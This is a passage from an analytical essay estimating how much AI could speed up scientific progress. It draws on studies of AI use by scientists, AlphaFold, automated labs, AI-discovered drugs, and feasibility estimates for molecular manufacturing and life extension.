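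*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined the survey of 637 scientists mentioned earlier with 15 million conversations with Google's AI model Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They reported saving seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving seven hours would mean doing the same work about 18% faster.

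Scientists spend some of the saved time checking the AI's output. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes study co-leader Mihai Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved do not already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it works about 13% faster.

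In the survey, 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Even with a growing backlog, a laboratory that tests the same number of ideas each year will discover more if it can pick better ones from the longer list. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, so it can't show whether laboratories are choosing better ones.

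The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, so the typical scientist could save less time than the respondents reported. People also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, but the result is a reason to prefer experiments to surveys.

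Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes such an experiment. In March 2026 the company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two free months of its agent Claude Code. Six months later, these researchers had begun 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not produced more papers. The extra projects may still lead to papers, since six months is a short time to finish one. Even so, these researchers work mostly with data on a computer, and doing that work faster did not quickly lead to more finished work.

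The same study shows why comparisons without random assignment can mislead. Researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who had not, but the experiment did not find that the agents increased output.

In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a preprint by a doctoral student at MIT, reported a much stronger result. It described an industrial laboratory that gave 1,018 materials scientists an AI tool in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Prominent economists praised the preprint, and *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay on AI policy from Google DeepMind, linked to it. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn.

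The largest projected gains come from modelling. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions, then estimated what would happen if AI did all the non-physical work in science on the same budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports the estimates as 15 to 16 times the output in some computational fields, and three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. The second range is plausible because it lies between two theoretical limits. If 40% of the work stays slow, Amdahl's law gives a limit of 2.5, and Jones's formula with θ = −1 gives 6.25 if money can move to the remaining tasks.

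With today's AI and universal adoption, Anthropic's model gives a factor of 2.02 for statistics and 1.41 for chemistry. Nobody has observed gains of that size across a field. One reason may be how scientists use AI. The scientists Anthropic interviewed considered generating ideas the most important activity for new discoveries, but it made up only 4.2% of sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing account for over half of scientific messages among academic users of ChatGPT. In their survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though this measures scientists' hopes more than the pace of science.

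### AlphaFold, from prediction to use

AlphaFold gives researchers the best chance to see how a large gain in one task affects the rest of a science. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy on most of the proteins in CASP, a contest in which entrants predict unpublished protein structures.

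Google DeepMind then released the predictions for free. According to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), the public database grew from 360,000 structures to 214 million in 2022. Experimenters had solved about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s. Hassabis's "billion years of PhD time" seems to come from multiplying 200 million structures by the roughly five years a doctoral student might spend on one.

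Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that laboratories kept solving protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's predictions became available. They used the predictions mainly as a first draft when turning X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional model. For proteins with no close relative among the solved structures, more than half of new X-ray structures used an AlphaFold draft by the end of the study period, according to the summary in NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026).

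Hill and Stein measured the effect on other biology using a catalogue of 570,000 well-studied proteins. Only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so its predictions added information mainly about the rest. The number of papers about the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers about the solved ones, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. Because these increases are relative, biologists may have done more research in total or moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones.

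In early drug research, the next stage, researchers test whether small molecules bind to the protein they want a drug to affect. Hill and Stein found no significant shift in published tests towards proteins with newly predicted structures. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many such tests private. Still, within three years, a more than thousandfold increase in available structures had led to a modest shift in basic research and no detectable shift in early drug research.

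Hill and Stein doubt that experimenters had already determined the shapes of the proteins that matter for drugs, because by one estimate drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those. They think it more likely that knowing a protein's shape is not enough, since biologists also have to show, in cells and animals, what the protein does and whether changing it would help a patient. The number of papers linking proteins with newly predicted shapes to disease had risen steeply by 2024, so drug research may follow.

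Patent citations give a more favourable picture. *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) found that research building on AlphaFold 2 was 23% to 34% more likely to be cited in a patent than other structural biology research. Research building on other leading new methods had a similar advantage. Individual researchers who built on AlphaFold published 2.5% more papers, and laboratories 5.1% more. By these measures, AlphaFold has been one of several excellent new methods.

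Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also found that AlphaFold's users submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures, which seems to conflict with the flat total that Hill and Stein report. Both findings can be true if the busiest laboratories adopted AlphaFold first, or if its users took on work that others would have done. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but matching is less reliable than random assignment.

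A patent is also weak evidence that a treatment works, because companies usually file before they test a drug in people. A study in *Science* of over 100 AI drug companies concluded that they patent molecules too early. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) argues that the study is based on a misunderstanding of how drug patents work. The dispute is about policy, but it shows that patent counts are a poor measure of the pace of medicine.

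### Inside a robot laboratory

If experiments are the bottleneck, one solution is to automate them. A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, works in a loop to make inorganic materials from powders.

1. Software chooses a compound that calculations predict to be stable, and a model trained on published recipes suggests ingredients and a temperature.
2. A robot weighs and mixes the powders.
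3. A robotic arm loads the mixture into one of four furnaces.
4. After heating, another robot grinds the product and an instrument passes X-rays through it, producing a pattern that depends on the crystals inside.
5. Software estimates from the pattern how much of the intended compound has formed. If the answer is less than half, the software changes the recipe and the loop starts again.

In 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the system had tried 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which the team described as new. Outside chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024). They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different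 atoms share the same positions at random. The software had identified these compounds as new because it assumed that each kind of atom had its own position.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but defended A-Lab as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That defence is reasonable for the robots, which mixed, heated and measured hundreds of samples with little help. But the claim of discovery depended on step 5, the software's analysis, and its mistakes were hard to spot without expert chemists. If nobody checks the analysis, a laboratory that produces 21 results a day can get all of them wrong.

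Robots also help more with parallel work than with serial work. If each experiment takes a day, a laboratory with 20 furnaces can run 200 independent experiments in ten days. But ten experiments that each depend on the previous one also take ten days, however many furnaces there are. A human team that takes weekends off would need 12 days for those ten experiments, so the robot would be only 1.2 times as fast.

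Automated laboratories can also run only a narrow range of experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that they can mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) adds that such laboratories are expensive and still at an early stage. Google DeepMind is nevertheless building one. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them, which should show how far costs can fall.

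### Ideas from AI, tested at the bench

A few laboratories have tested hypotheses that came from AI. Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Peltz chose two candidates based on the literature and decades of experience. Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, Peltz's two showed no benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring and promoted the growth of new liver cells.

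Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert. Its choices were also not very surprising. Another fibrosis researcher told New Scientist in 2025 that scientists already knew these drugs act against fibrosis. The result is still useful to Peltz, who needed a drug that works in liver cells and had picked two that don't. Trials are needed to find out whether the drug works in patients.

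In the best-known case, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of antibiotic-resistant bacteria spreads resistance between species. They had found that pieces of DNA acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new hosts, but had not yet published this. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, it returned five hypotheses within two days, with the team's answer at the top.

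This doesn't mean that AI did ten years of research in two days. New Scientist pointed out that the team's 2023 paper, which Co-Scientist had as background, already described this kind of DNA taking tails from viruses. Much of the decade went on experiments, and a laboratory that started with Co-Scientist's list would still have had to find out which of the five hypotheses was right. Penadés thinks having the idea at the start would have saved his team years, which seems likely. The team would have saved that time by skipping experiments on wrong ideas, as in the four-step project described earlier.

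### How much of a drug's timeline can AI save?

Drug development has well-documented stages, so possible time savings are easier to calculate than in most sciences. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimates the time and success rate of each stage before human trials. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), by the industry group BIO, measures the later stages from 2011 to 2020.

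| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1 year | 80% |
| Choosing the most promising ones | 1.5 years | 75% |
| Improving them | 2 years | 85% |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1, mainly safety in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2, first real test of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3, large trials | 3.3 years | 58% |
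| Approval | 1.3 years | 91% |

These stages add up to 16 years, and only about 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. The 16 years don't include the time biologists spent identifying a target, which may have taken decades.

AI has most obviously sped up the first three stages, which together take 4.5 years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both a target and a molecule for a lung disease, and had a candidate ready for safety tests in 18 months. If every project did that, the total would fall from 16 years to 13, which is 1.2 times as fast. If the first three stages took no time at all, the total would be 11.5 years, or 1.4 times as fast. If AI could also replace the safety tests in cells and animals, the process would be 1.5 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, all the stages together would have to take 19 months, which is less than the average phase 1 stage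 takes now.

Choosing the right target could save far more time than designing molecules faster. Suppose the first two drugs for a disease fail in phase 2, researchers must learn from each failure before they can choose the next target, and the third drug succeeds. Each failure takes 11.4 years, so patients wait almost 39 years, including the time to develop the third drug.

| What changes | Years until a drug reaches patients | Speed-up factor |
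|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.8 | 1 |
| AI designs each molecule instantly | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| AI picks the right target first time | 16 | 2.4 |
| Both | 11.5 | 3.4 |

Companies usually try several targets at once, so real waits are often shorter. They can also overlap stages, as the makers of the COVID-19 vaccines did, or run smaller trials if a drug works very well, as Amodei hopes. AI would then save time during the trials, which take up most of it. Faster design can also increase the number of new drugs without shortening the wait for any particular one, if someone pays for the extra trials and finds the patients.

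There are still few results in patients. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase 1 by the end of 2023. Of these, 21 (88%) had passed, compared with the usual 52%. If this phase 1 rate held and nothing else changed, about 13% of drugs entering trials would reach the market instead of 8%. Four of the ten molecules that had finished phase 2 had passed. With so few drugs, the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%, so we can't tell whether AI helps at the stage where most drugs fail.

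Insilico's drug, rentosertib, has since produced one of the more encouraging results. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually stiffens the lungs. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in June 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 ml more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. But each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller benefit. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that lasts years, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems.

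Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. The companies Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it with physics simulations and machine learning, and in December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported that it had succeeded in phase 3 trials. More than half of the patients had at least 90% clearer skin after 16 weeks. People disagree about whether to call it an AI-designed drug, since much of the design relied on conventional physics. It also blocks the same protein as a drug that has been on sale since 2022. The phase 3 programme took about two years, and it is not obvious how better software could have shortened it.

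Other AI drugs have failed in trials. In 2023, BenevolentAI's eczema treatment did no better than a placebo against itching and inflammation. In 2025, Recursion dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit. About seven in ten drugs fail in phase 2 anyway, so these two failures are weak evidence about AI in general.

### More papers, slower progress?

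Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could make matters worse. They start from the production-progress paradox, in which papers multiply without a similar increase in progress. If producing papers were the bottleneck, more papers should have led to more progress. They suspect the bottleneck comes later, when other scientists have to notice, check and absorb a new idea. If so, AI that helps everyone write faster would give reviewers and readers more to get through and make good ideas harder to notice.

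They also worry about errors. In a 2023 review, they collected evidence that data leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. Leakage happens when information about the test answers gets into the data a model learns from, making the model look more accurate than it is. Scientists with little training in machine learning can easily make this mistake, and readers can easily miss it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training.

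Their last concern is that good predictions can lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept improving their predictions by adding more circles to their model. A powerful prediction tool might have helped them do this for longer and delayed the discovery that the planets orbit the Sun.

Some evidence supports the first worry. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, estimated that scientists who began writing with AI produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. They also found that complex prose, once a sign of a better paper, was a sign of a worse one among papers written with AI, so polished writing is no longer a useful clue for reviewers sorting manuscripts.

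None of this shows that AI has slowed science down. Progress per paper can fall while total progress rises. AI can also help with checking, as readers of Masullo's draft proof found. Leakage is much less of a danger in fields with a blind test such as CASP, because the answers are not public when entrants make their predictions. Kapoor and Narayanan present the slowdown as a risk that universities and funders could reduce by rewarding something other than volume.

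AI may also steer scientists towards the same few subjects. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet as a group, papers that used AI covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower than other papers did, and later papers that built on the same AI-assisted work cited one another 22% less. Scientists probably gather in the same subjects because AI works best where data are plentiful. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* draws on the study to argue that major discoveries tend to come from new ways of observing nature, which better analysis of old data can't supply.

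The threefold difference in output probably exaggerates AI's effect on a scientist's productivity, because ambitious scientists with large teams may adopt new tools first, just as the social scientists who chose coding agents were already more productive. The narrowing is small by comparison, and most of the papers date from before chatbots. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who write with AI cite a wider range of work, including more recent and less famous papers. In the Google survey, most respondents said AI had broadened research in their field, though about half also said it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

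In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes both effects in one project. He let Claude look for problems that suited its abilities, and it found uses for the same kind of exact calculation in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but of little interest until specialists steered the work towards questions they cared about.

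AlphaFold is the clearest counterexample to narrowing, since biologists turned to proteins that few people had studied. But it may be unusual. Nearly every known protein has a recorded sequence, so AlphaFold could make predictions for obscure proteins as well as famous ones. A model that predicts how patients will respond to a treatment needs patient records, which are most plentiful for the diseases that researchers already study.

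## Applying the method to nanotechnology

Many of the important experiments in molecular manufacturing need machines that nobody can build yet, whereas drug developers already know how to run their slow experiments. How soon the technology could arrive therefore depends mostly on how many generations of tools must be built first and how many attempts each generation takes.

Eric Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for machines that place atoms in chosen positions. Most products sold as nanotechnology have little to do with such machines. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) quotes the US government's definition, which begins with research at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A sunscreen with very fine zinc oxide particles fits that scale, although nobody controlled where its atoms went. Drexler later switched to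 "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

### Drexler's proposal

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift and react when they happen to collide in the right way. In 1981, Drexler proposed using a machine to hold a reactive molecule and press it against the spot where it should bond, a process now called mechanosynthesis. He named such machines assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes his claim that they would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". His later designs are desktop factories, in which rows of fixed machines would make tiny parts and larger machines would join them.

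*Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992) covers the engineering of gears, bearings, pumps and mechanical computers, mostly made of stiff, diamond-like materials. Much of the book is about speed, errors and heat.

Small parts can move very fast. Slashdot's review of the book gives a rate of more than a million operations per second for each device. Even so, a single device adding a million atoms per second would need over a billion years to build a gram of product, according to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. At that rate, making a kilogram of carbon parts in a day would take about 600 trillion devices.

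Heat makes an arm wobble, which can put a molecule in the wrong place. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give the size of the wobble as

wobble = √(kT / stiffness)

where kT, Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, measures the energy of random thermal motion. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. An arm 100 times softer wobbles by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than that distance. This is why Drexler wanted stiff materials. He calculated that a stiff arm of about 4 million atoms might make only one error in 10¹⁵ operations.

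His smallest complete assembler has about 20 million atoms, and Freitas and Merkle report that it could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. At that error rate, about 82% of the copies would be perfect if each operation places one atom.

Moving parts also produce heat, which a tightly packed factory has to remove. Drexler calculated these losses too, but nobody has been able to measure them in a real machine of this kind.

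### Would it work?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms near a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit, he said, because they are also made of atoms, and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

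*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler answered that assemblers don't need fingers, because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another. Ribosomes, the machines in cells that make proteins, join molecules without gripping every atom. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work only in water and can't make steel, silicon or most other materials modern technology depends on. He argued that without something like an enzyme to guide them, two molecules pushed together would usually react in the wrong way. Drexler could choose reactions that did work, but Smalley expected these to be "a very, very short list".

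Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had heard of no scientist who would endorse the claim about water, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Experiments have since supported him on this. In 2026, researchers at a Canadian company reported bonding carbon to silicon, and carbon to carbon, by pushing molecules together in a vacuum. Smalley's remark about the short list has held up better, since the company has demonstrated only a handful of reactions, and one of them worked about half the time on bare silicon.

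The physicist Richard Jones made a different criticism in *Soft Machines* (2004). He accepted that molecular machines are possible, since cells are full of them, but doubted that they should look like shrunken factory equipment. At the nanoscale, water behaves like treacle, surfaces cling together and heat constantly shakes everything. Cells take advantage of these conditions. Proteins fold with the help of the water around them, and some molecular motors work by letting random jolts push them forwards but not back. Stiff gears would have to resist the same forces. Jones also asked how a factory could take in raw materials without letting stray molecules into its clean interior.

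Another worry is that surfaces may be unstable. *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes the objection that the outer layers of a tiny diamond ball turn into graphite. Someone replied that adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice covered in hydrogen, is stable enough to melt at 270°C and crystallise again. Both claims can be true if hydrogen on the surface prevents the change to graphite. A designer would then have to keep surfaces covered except where a reaction is meant to happen.

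In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council found that Drexler's arguments use accepted science but that building the structures would require "tools that do not yet exist". The committee did not call the idea impossible, but it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that could test the models. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which came 54 years before the first satellite.

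### What people have built

One route starts with molecules that assemble themselves. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded a long strand of DNA into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across, using roughly 200 short strands to hold each one together. In 2018 a team in Munich reported a DNA arm 25 nanometres long that electric fields could swing to a new position within milliseconds. Protein designers, helped by programs such as AlphaFold, can now make proteins unlike any in nature, including rings that fit around axles.

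DNA and protein machines are still poor at building things. In 2013 David Leigh's team in Manchester made a molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. It took about 12 hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds up to 20 a second, almost a million times faster. DNA and proteins are also soft, so an arm made from them can bring a molecule close to its target but may wobble too much to reach one particular atom rather than its neighbour.

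The other route uses scanning probes, instruments that can sense and move single atoms. Physicists at IBM first arranged xenon atoms on nickel this way around 1990, but xenon rests only loosely on the metal, and machine parts need strong bonds.

The best results come from CBN Nano Technologies, the Ottawa company mentioned above. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes its method, which reverses the usual arrangement of a sharp tip over a flat surface. The probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat top, and it faces a surface dotted with upright molecules. Each molecule is an adamantane cage on three legs, with a pair of carbon atoms at the top and an iodine atom as a cap. The researchers use these molecules both to image the probe and to react with it. Adding carbon takes five steps.

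1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the probe, leaving two reactive spots.
2. They use a voltage to knock the iodine off one molecule.
3. They line the molecule up with the spots and set the voltage to zero.
4. They push the two sides together and pull them apart, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, until a scan shows a change.
5. They move to a fresh molecule, which photographs the result and can supply the next pair of carbon atoms.

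*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) used this method to place nine carbon pairs in an X shape. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) worked on bare silicon and also removed about ten silicon atoms in an L shape.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
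|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | −269°C | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom | −269°C | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom | −196°C | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | −269°C | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Add a carbon pair to a prepared spot | −269°C | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Add a second pair beside it | −269°C | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
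| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | −269°C | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair | −269°C | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |

The last four operations build one structure of eight carbon atoms. Multiplying their success rates gives about a 70% chance of completing it without a mistake. Those rates are impressive for eight atoms but far too low for building a machine. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mentions a design for a manipulator arm with only 2,596 atoms. If each step placed two atoms, a 50% chance of building the arm without a mistake would require an error rate of about 1 in 1,900 per step. The carbon steps on prepared spots now fail between 1 time in 37 and 1 time in 6.

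Correcting mistakes would help, and Blue and colleagues removed one stray silicon atom. But all these operations took place in extreme cold, while Drexler's machines are meant to work at room temperature. Neither 2026 paper gives the time per operation. The company treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, so outsiders have to ask for it.

### What nobody knows yet

| Question | How to answer it | Reason |
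|---|---|---|
| Would a given gear keep its shape at room temperature? | Computation | Stiff structures are fairly easy to model |
| Does a new protein design fold and grip its target? | Tests lasting days or weeks | Laboratories can make proteins to order |
| Which bond breaks first if two are almost equally strong? | Tests lasting days | The difference is too small to calculate reliably |
| How much do sliding diamond-like parts wear? | Tools not yet built | Nobody can make the parts |
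| Can a factory keep stray molecules out? | Tools not yet built | It needs a working enclosure |
| Is the error rate below 1 in 100 million? | Tools not yet built | It needs hundreds of millions of operations |

Computation can already answer some important questions. Nanowerk's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* explains that small errors in a simulation matter less for stiff structures than for proteins. Reactions are harder to predict. When a molecule delivers carbon to silicon, either the carbon's bond to the molecule or its bond to the silicon can break. Blue and colleagues calculated that the two bonds differ in strength by less than 1%, so they could not tell which would break. They then made a tool with a carbon atom in place of germanium, which gave it a stronger bond. This tool removed silicon every time and never left carbon behind. They had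 also shortened the tool's legs, so the change of atom may not fully explain the result.

The error rate is one question that reasoning alone cannot settle. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 100 million, researchers would need about 300 million successful operations in a row. This would take 570 years at one operation a minute but five minutes at a million operations a second, so they would have to build a fast machine before they could find out how reliable it was.

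### Difficulty or neglect?

Progress since 1986 has been slow. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would help overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. By mid-2026 CBN had reached 18 carbon atoms in a pattern.

Lack of money explains part of this. A 2003 US law authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, but The New Atlantis complained that virtually all federal funding was going to "far more mundane nanoscale research". CBN had a much larger budget than most others who had tried. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) describes a C$220 million project, including C$40 million of public money. CBN was founded in 2017 and was building small carbon structures within nine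 years, which suggests that others might have done so earlier with similar support.

The same project is also evidence of difficulty. *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (Henderson, 2019) reported a five-year plan to commercialise the technology. Seven years later, the published results are still a long way from a product. Neglect and difficulty are also related, since funders may have stayed away because experts like Smalley told them it couldn't work.

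The protein route has had far more funding, because biologists wanted new drugs and enzymes. It has not produced an arm that can place single atoms, but few people were trying to build one. The record partly supports both explanations, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that 40 years of slow progress reflect serious effort throughout.

### Could a superhuman designer get there quickly?

Yudkowsky and Soares think nanotechnology could advance faster than the pace of human research. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they argue that the first factory already exists, because a ribosome will make almost any protein if it receives the right instructions. Proteins can produce tougher materials, as they do in bone and wood. A good enough designer could therefore order proteins that build small, precise tools, and use those tools to build with stronger materials. They argue that evolution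 didn't do this because half an arm is useless, whereas a designer can plan the whole arm in advance. They see the problem as "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and don't expect testing to take very long. They call this their best guess and say that their wider argument about the dangers of AI doesn't depend on it.

Ribosomes are strong evidence for the first step, but bone and wood are weaker evidence for the later ones, because cells make them without controlling the position of each atom. The argument also doesn't specify how many steps are needed. Drexler's own plan, which works backwards from a finished factory, has roughly four stages.

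1. Proteins or DNA assemble themselves into a machine with a movable arm.
2. The arm, working in liquid, joins small building blocks into stiffer parts.
3. Those parts form a sealed machine with a dry interior, where more reactive chemistry is possible.
4. The sealed machine builds diamond-like parts, and from them the first small factory.

Each stage requires the machine built in the one before, so these are serial steps. Even a designer who made no mistakes would need four rounds of building and testing. If each round took two weeks, which is fast even for ordinary protein work, the total would be about two months.

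Building can also take much longer than two weeks if the tools are slow. A single probe placing two atoms a minute would take 19 years to place 20 million. At a ribosome's pace of roughly 300 atoms a second, the same job would take less than a day. This favours the protein route if its machines can work as fast on other materials.

A designer can save rounds by testing many designs at once, but the designs, like the six COVID-19 vaccine candidates, could all fail because of a shared mistake, such as a wrong assumption about how a surface behaves in water. The number of rounds therefore depends on how many such surprises there are and how well the designer can foresee them from existing data.

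### An estimate

Suppose human researchers need 100 rounds for each of the four stages, and each round takes 60 days of planning and 30 days of building and testing. These numbers are guesses. As a rough check, the nine years from CBN's founding to its 2026 results are enough time for about 37 such rounds, and that work covered only part of a stage.

total time = stages × rounds per stage × days per round

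| Case | Rounds per stage | Days per round | Total time | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 100 | 90 | 99 years | 1 |
| AI makes planning instant | 100 | 30 | 33 years | 3 |
| AI also needs fewer rounds | 10 | 30 | 3.3 years | 30 |
| Every design works first time | 1 | 30 | 4 months | 300 |

Instant planning alone triples the pace. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would also have to cut the rounds per stage from 100 to 30. That seems plausible for a much better designer, but no one has demonstrated it in this field.

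The estimate depends most on the number of rounds per stage. Doubling the number of stages raises the estimate from 3.3 years to 6.6. Varying the length of a round from 10 days to 120, with the other inputs as in the 3.3-year case, gives a range of 1.1 to 13 years. Varying the number of rounds per stage from 1 to 100 gives a range of four months to 33 years. The number of rounds per stage is also the hardest of the three to estimate, because nobody has completed even the first stage.

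None of these totals includes time to build new instruments. If two stages each needed an instrument that took two years to build, every case would take four years longer. That would hardly matter at the human pace, but the four-month case would then take more than four years. Molecular manufacturing could therefore arrive within weeks or months only if almost every design worked the first time and existing laboratories had all the necessary equipment.

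The first factory would also be far too small to be useful. A machine of 20 million carbon atoms would have to double about 61 times to reach a kilogram. If it doubled every hour, as Yudkowsky and Soares think such machines could, this would take two and a half days. If early versions took a month to copy themselves, it would take five years.

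## Applying the method to life extension

Molecular manufacturing requires tools that nobody has built. Researchers who study ageing already have drugs that make mice live about a third longer, but showing that a treatment makes people live longer could take from six months to more than a century. The time depends on how large the effect is, how soon it appears and how old the participants are.

### Three kinds of life extension

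Raising average life expectancy means preventing deaths, at any age and from any cause. Slowing ageing means making the risk of death climb more slowly as people get older. Reversing ageing means returning old people to the risk they had when they were younger.

An adult's risk of dying within a year doubles roughly every eight years of age, a pattern named after the actuary Benjamin Gompertz. Suppose each person in a group of 60-year-olds has a 1% risk of dying this year.

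| What changes at 60 | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 |
| Medicine halves the risk at every later age | 90 |
| Ageing runs at half speed, so the risk doubles every 16 years | 92 |
| One treatment resets the risk to that of a 40-year-old | 101 |
| Repeated treatments hold the risk at 1% | 129 |

Halving the risk of death at every age would only make people as safe as they were eight years earlier. To add 75 years this way, doctors would have to cut death rates more than 600-fold. Anyone who forecasts very long lives is therefore forecasting control over ageing itself, whether or not medicine also cures the main diseases.

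### How fast life expectancy is rising

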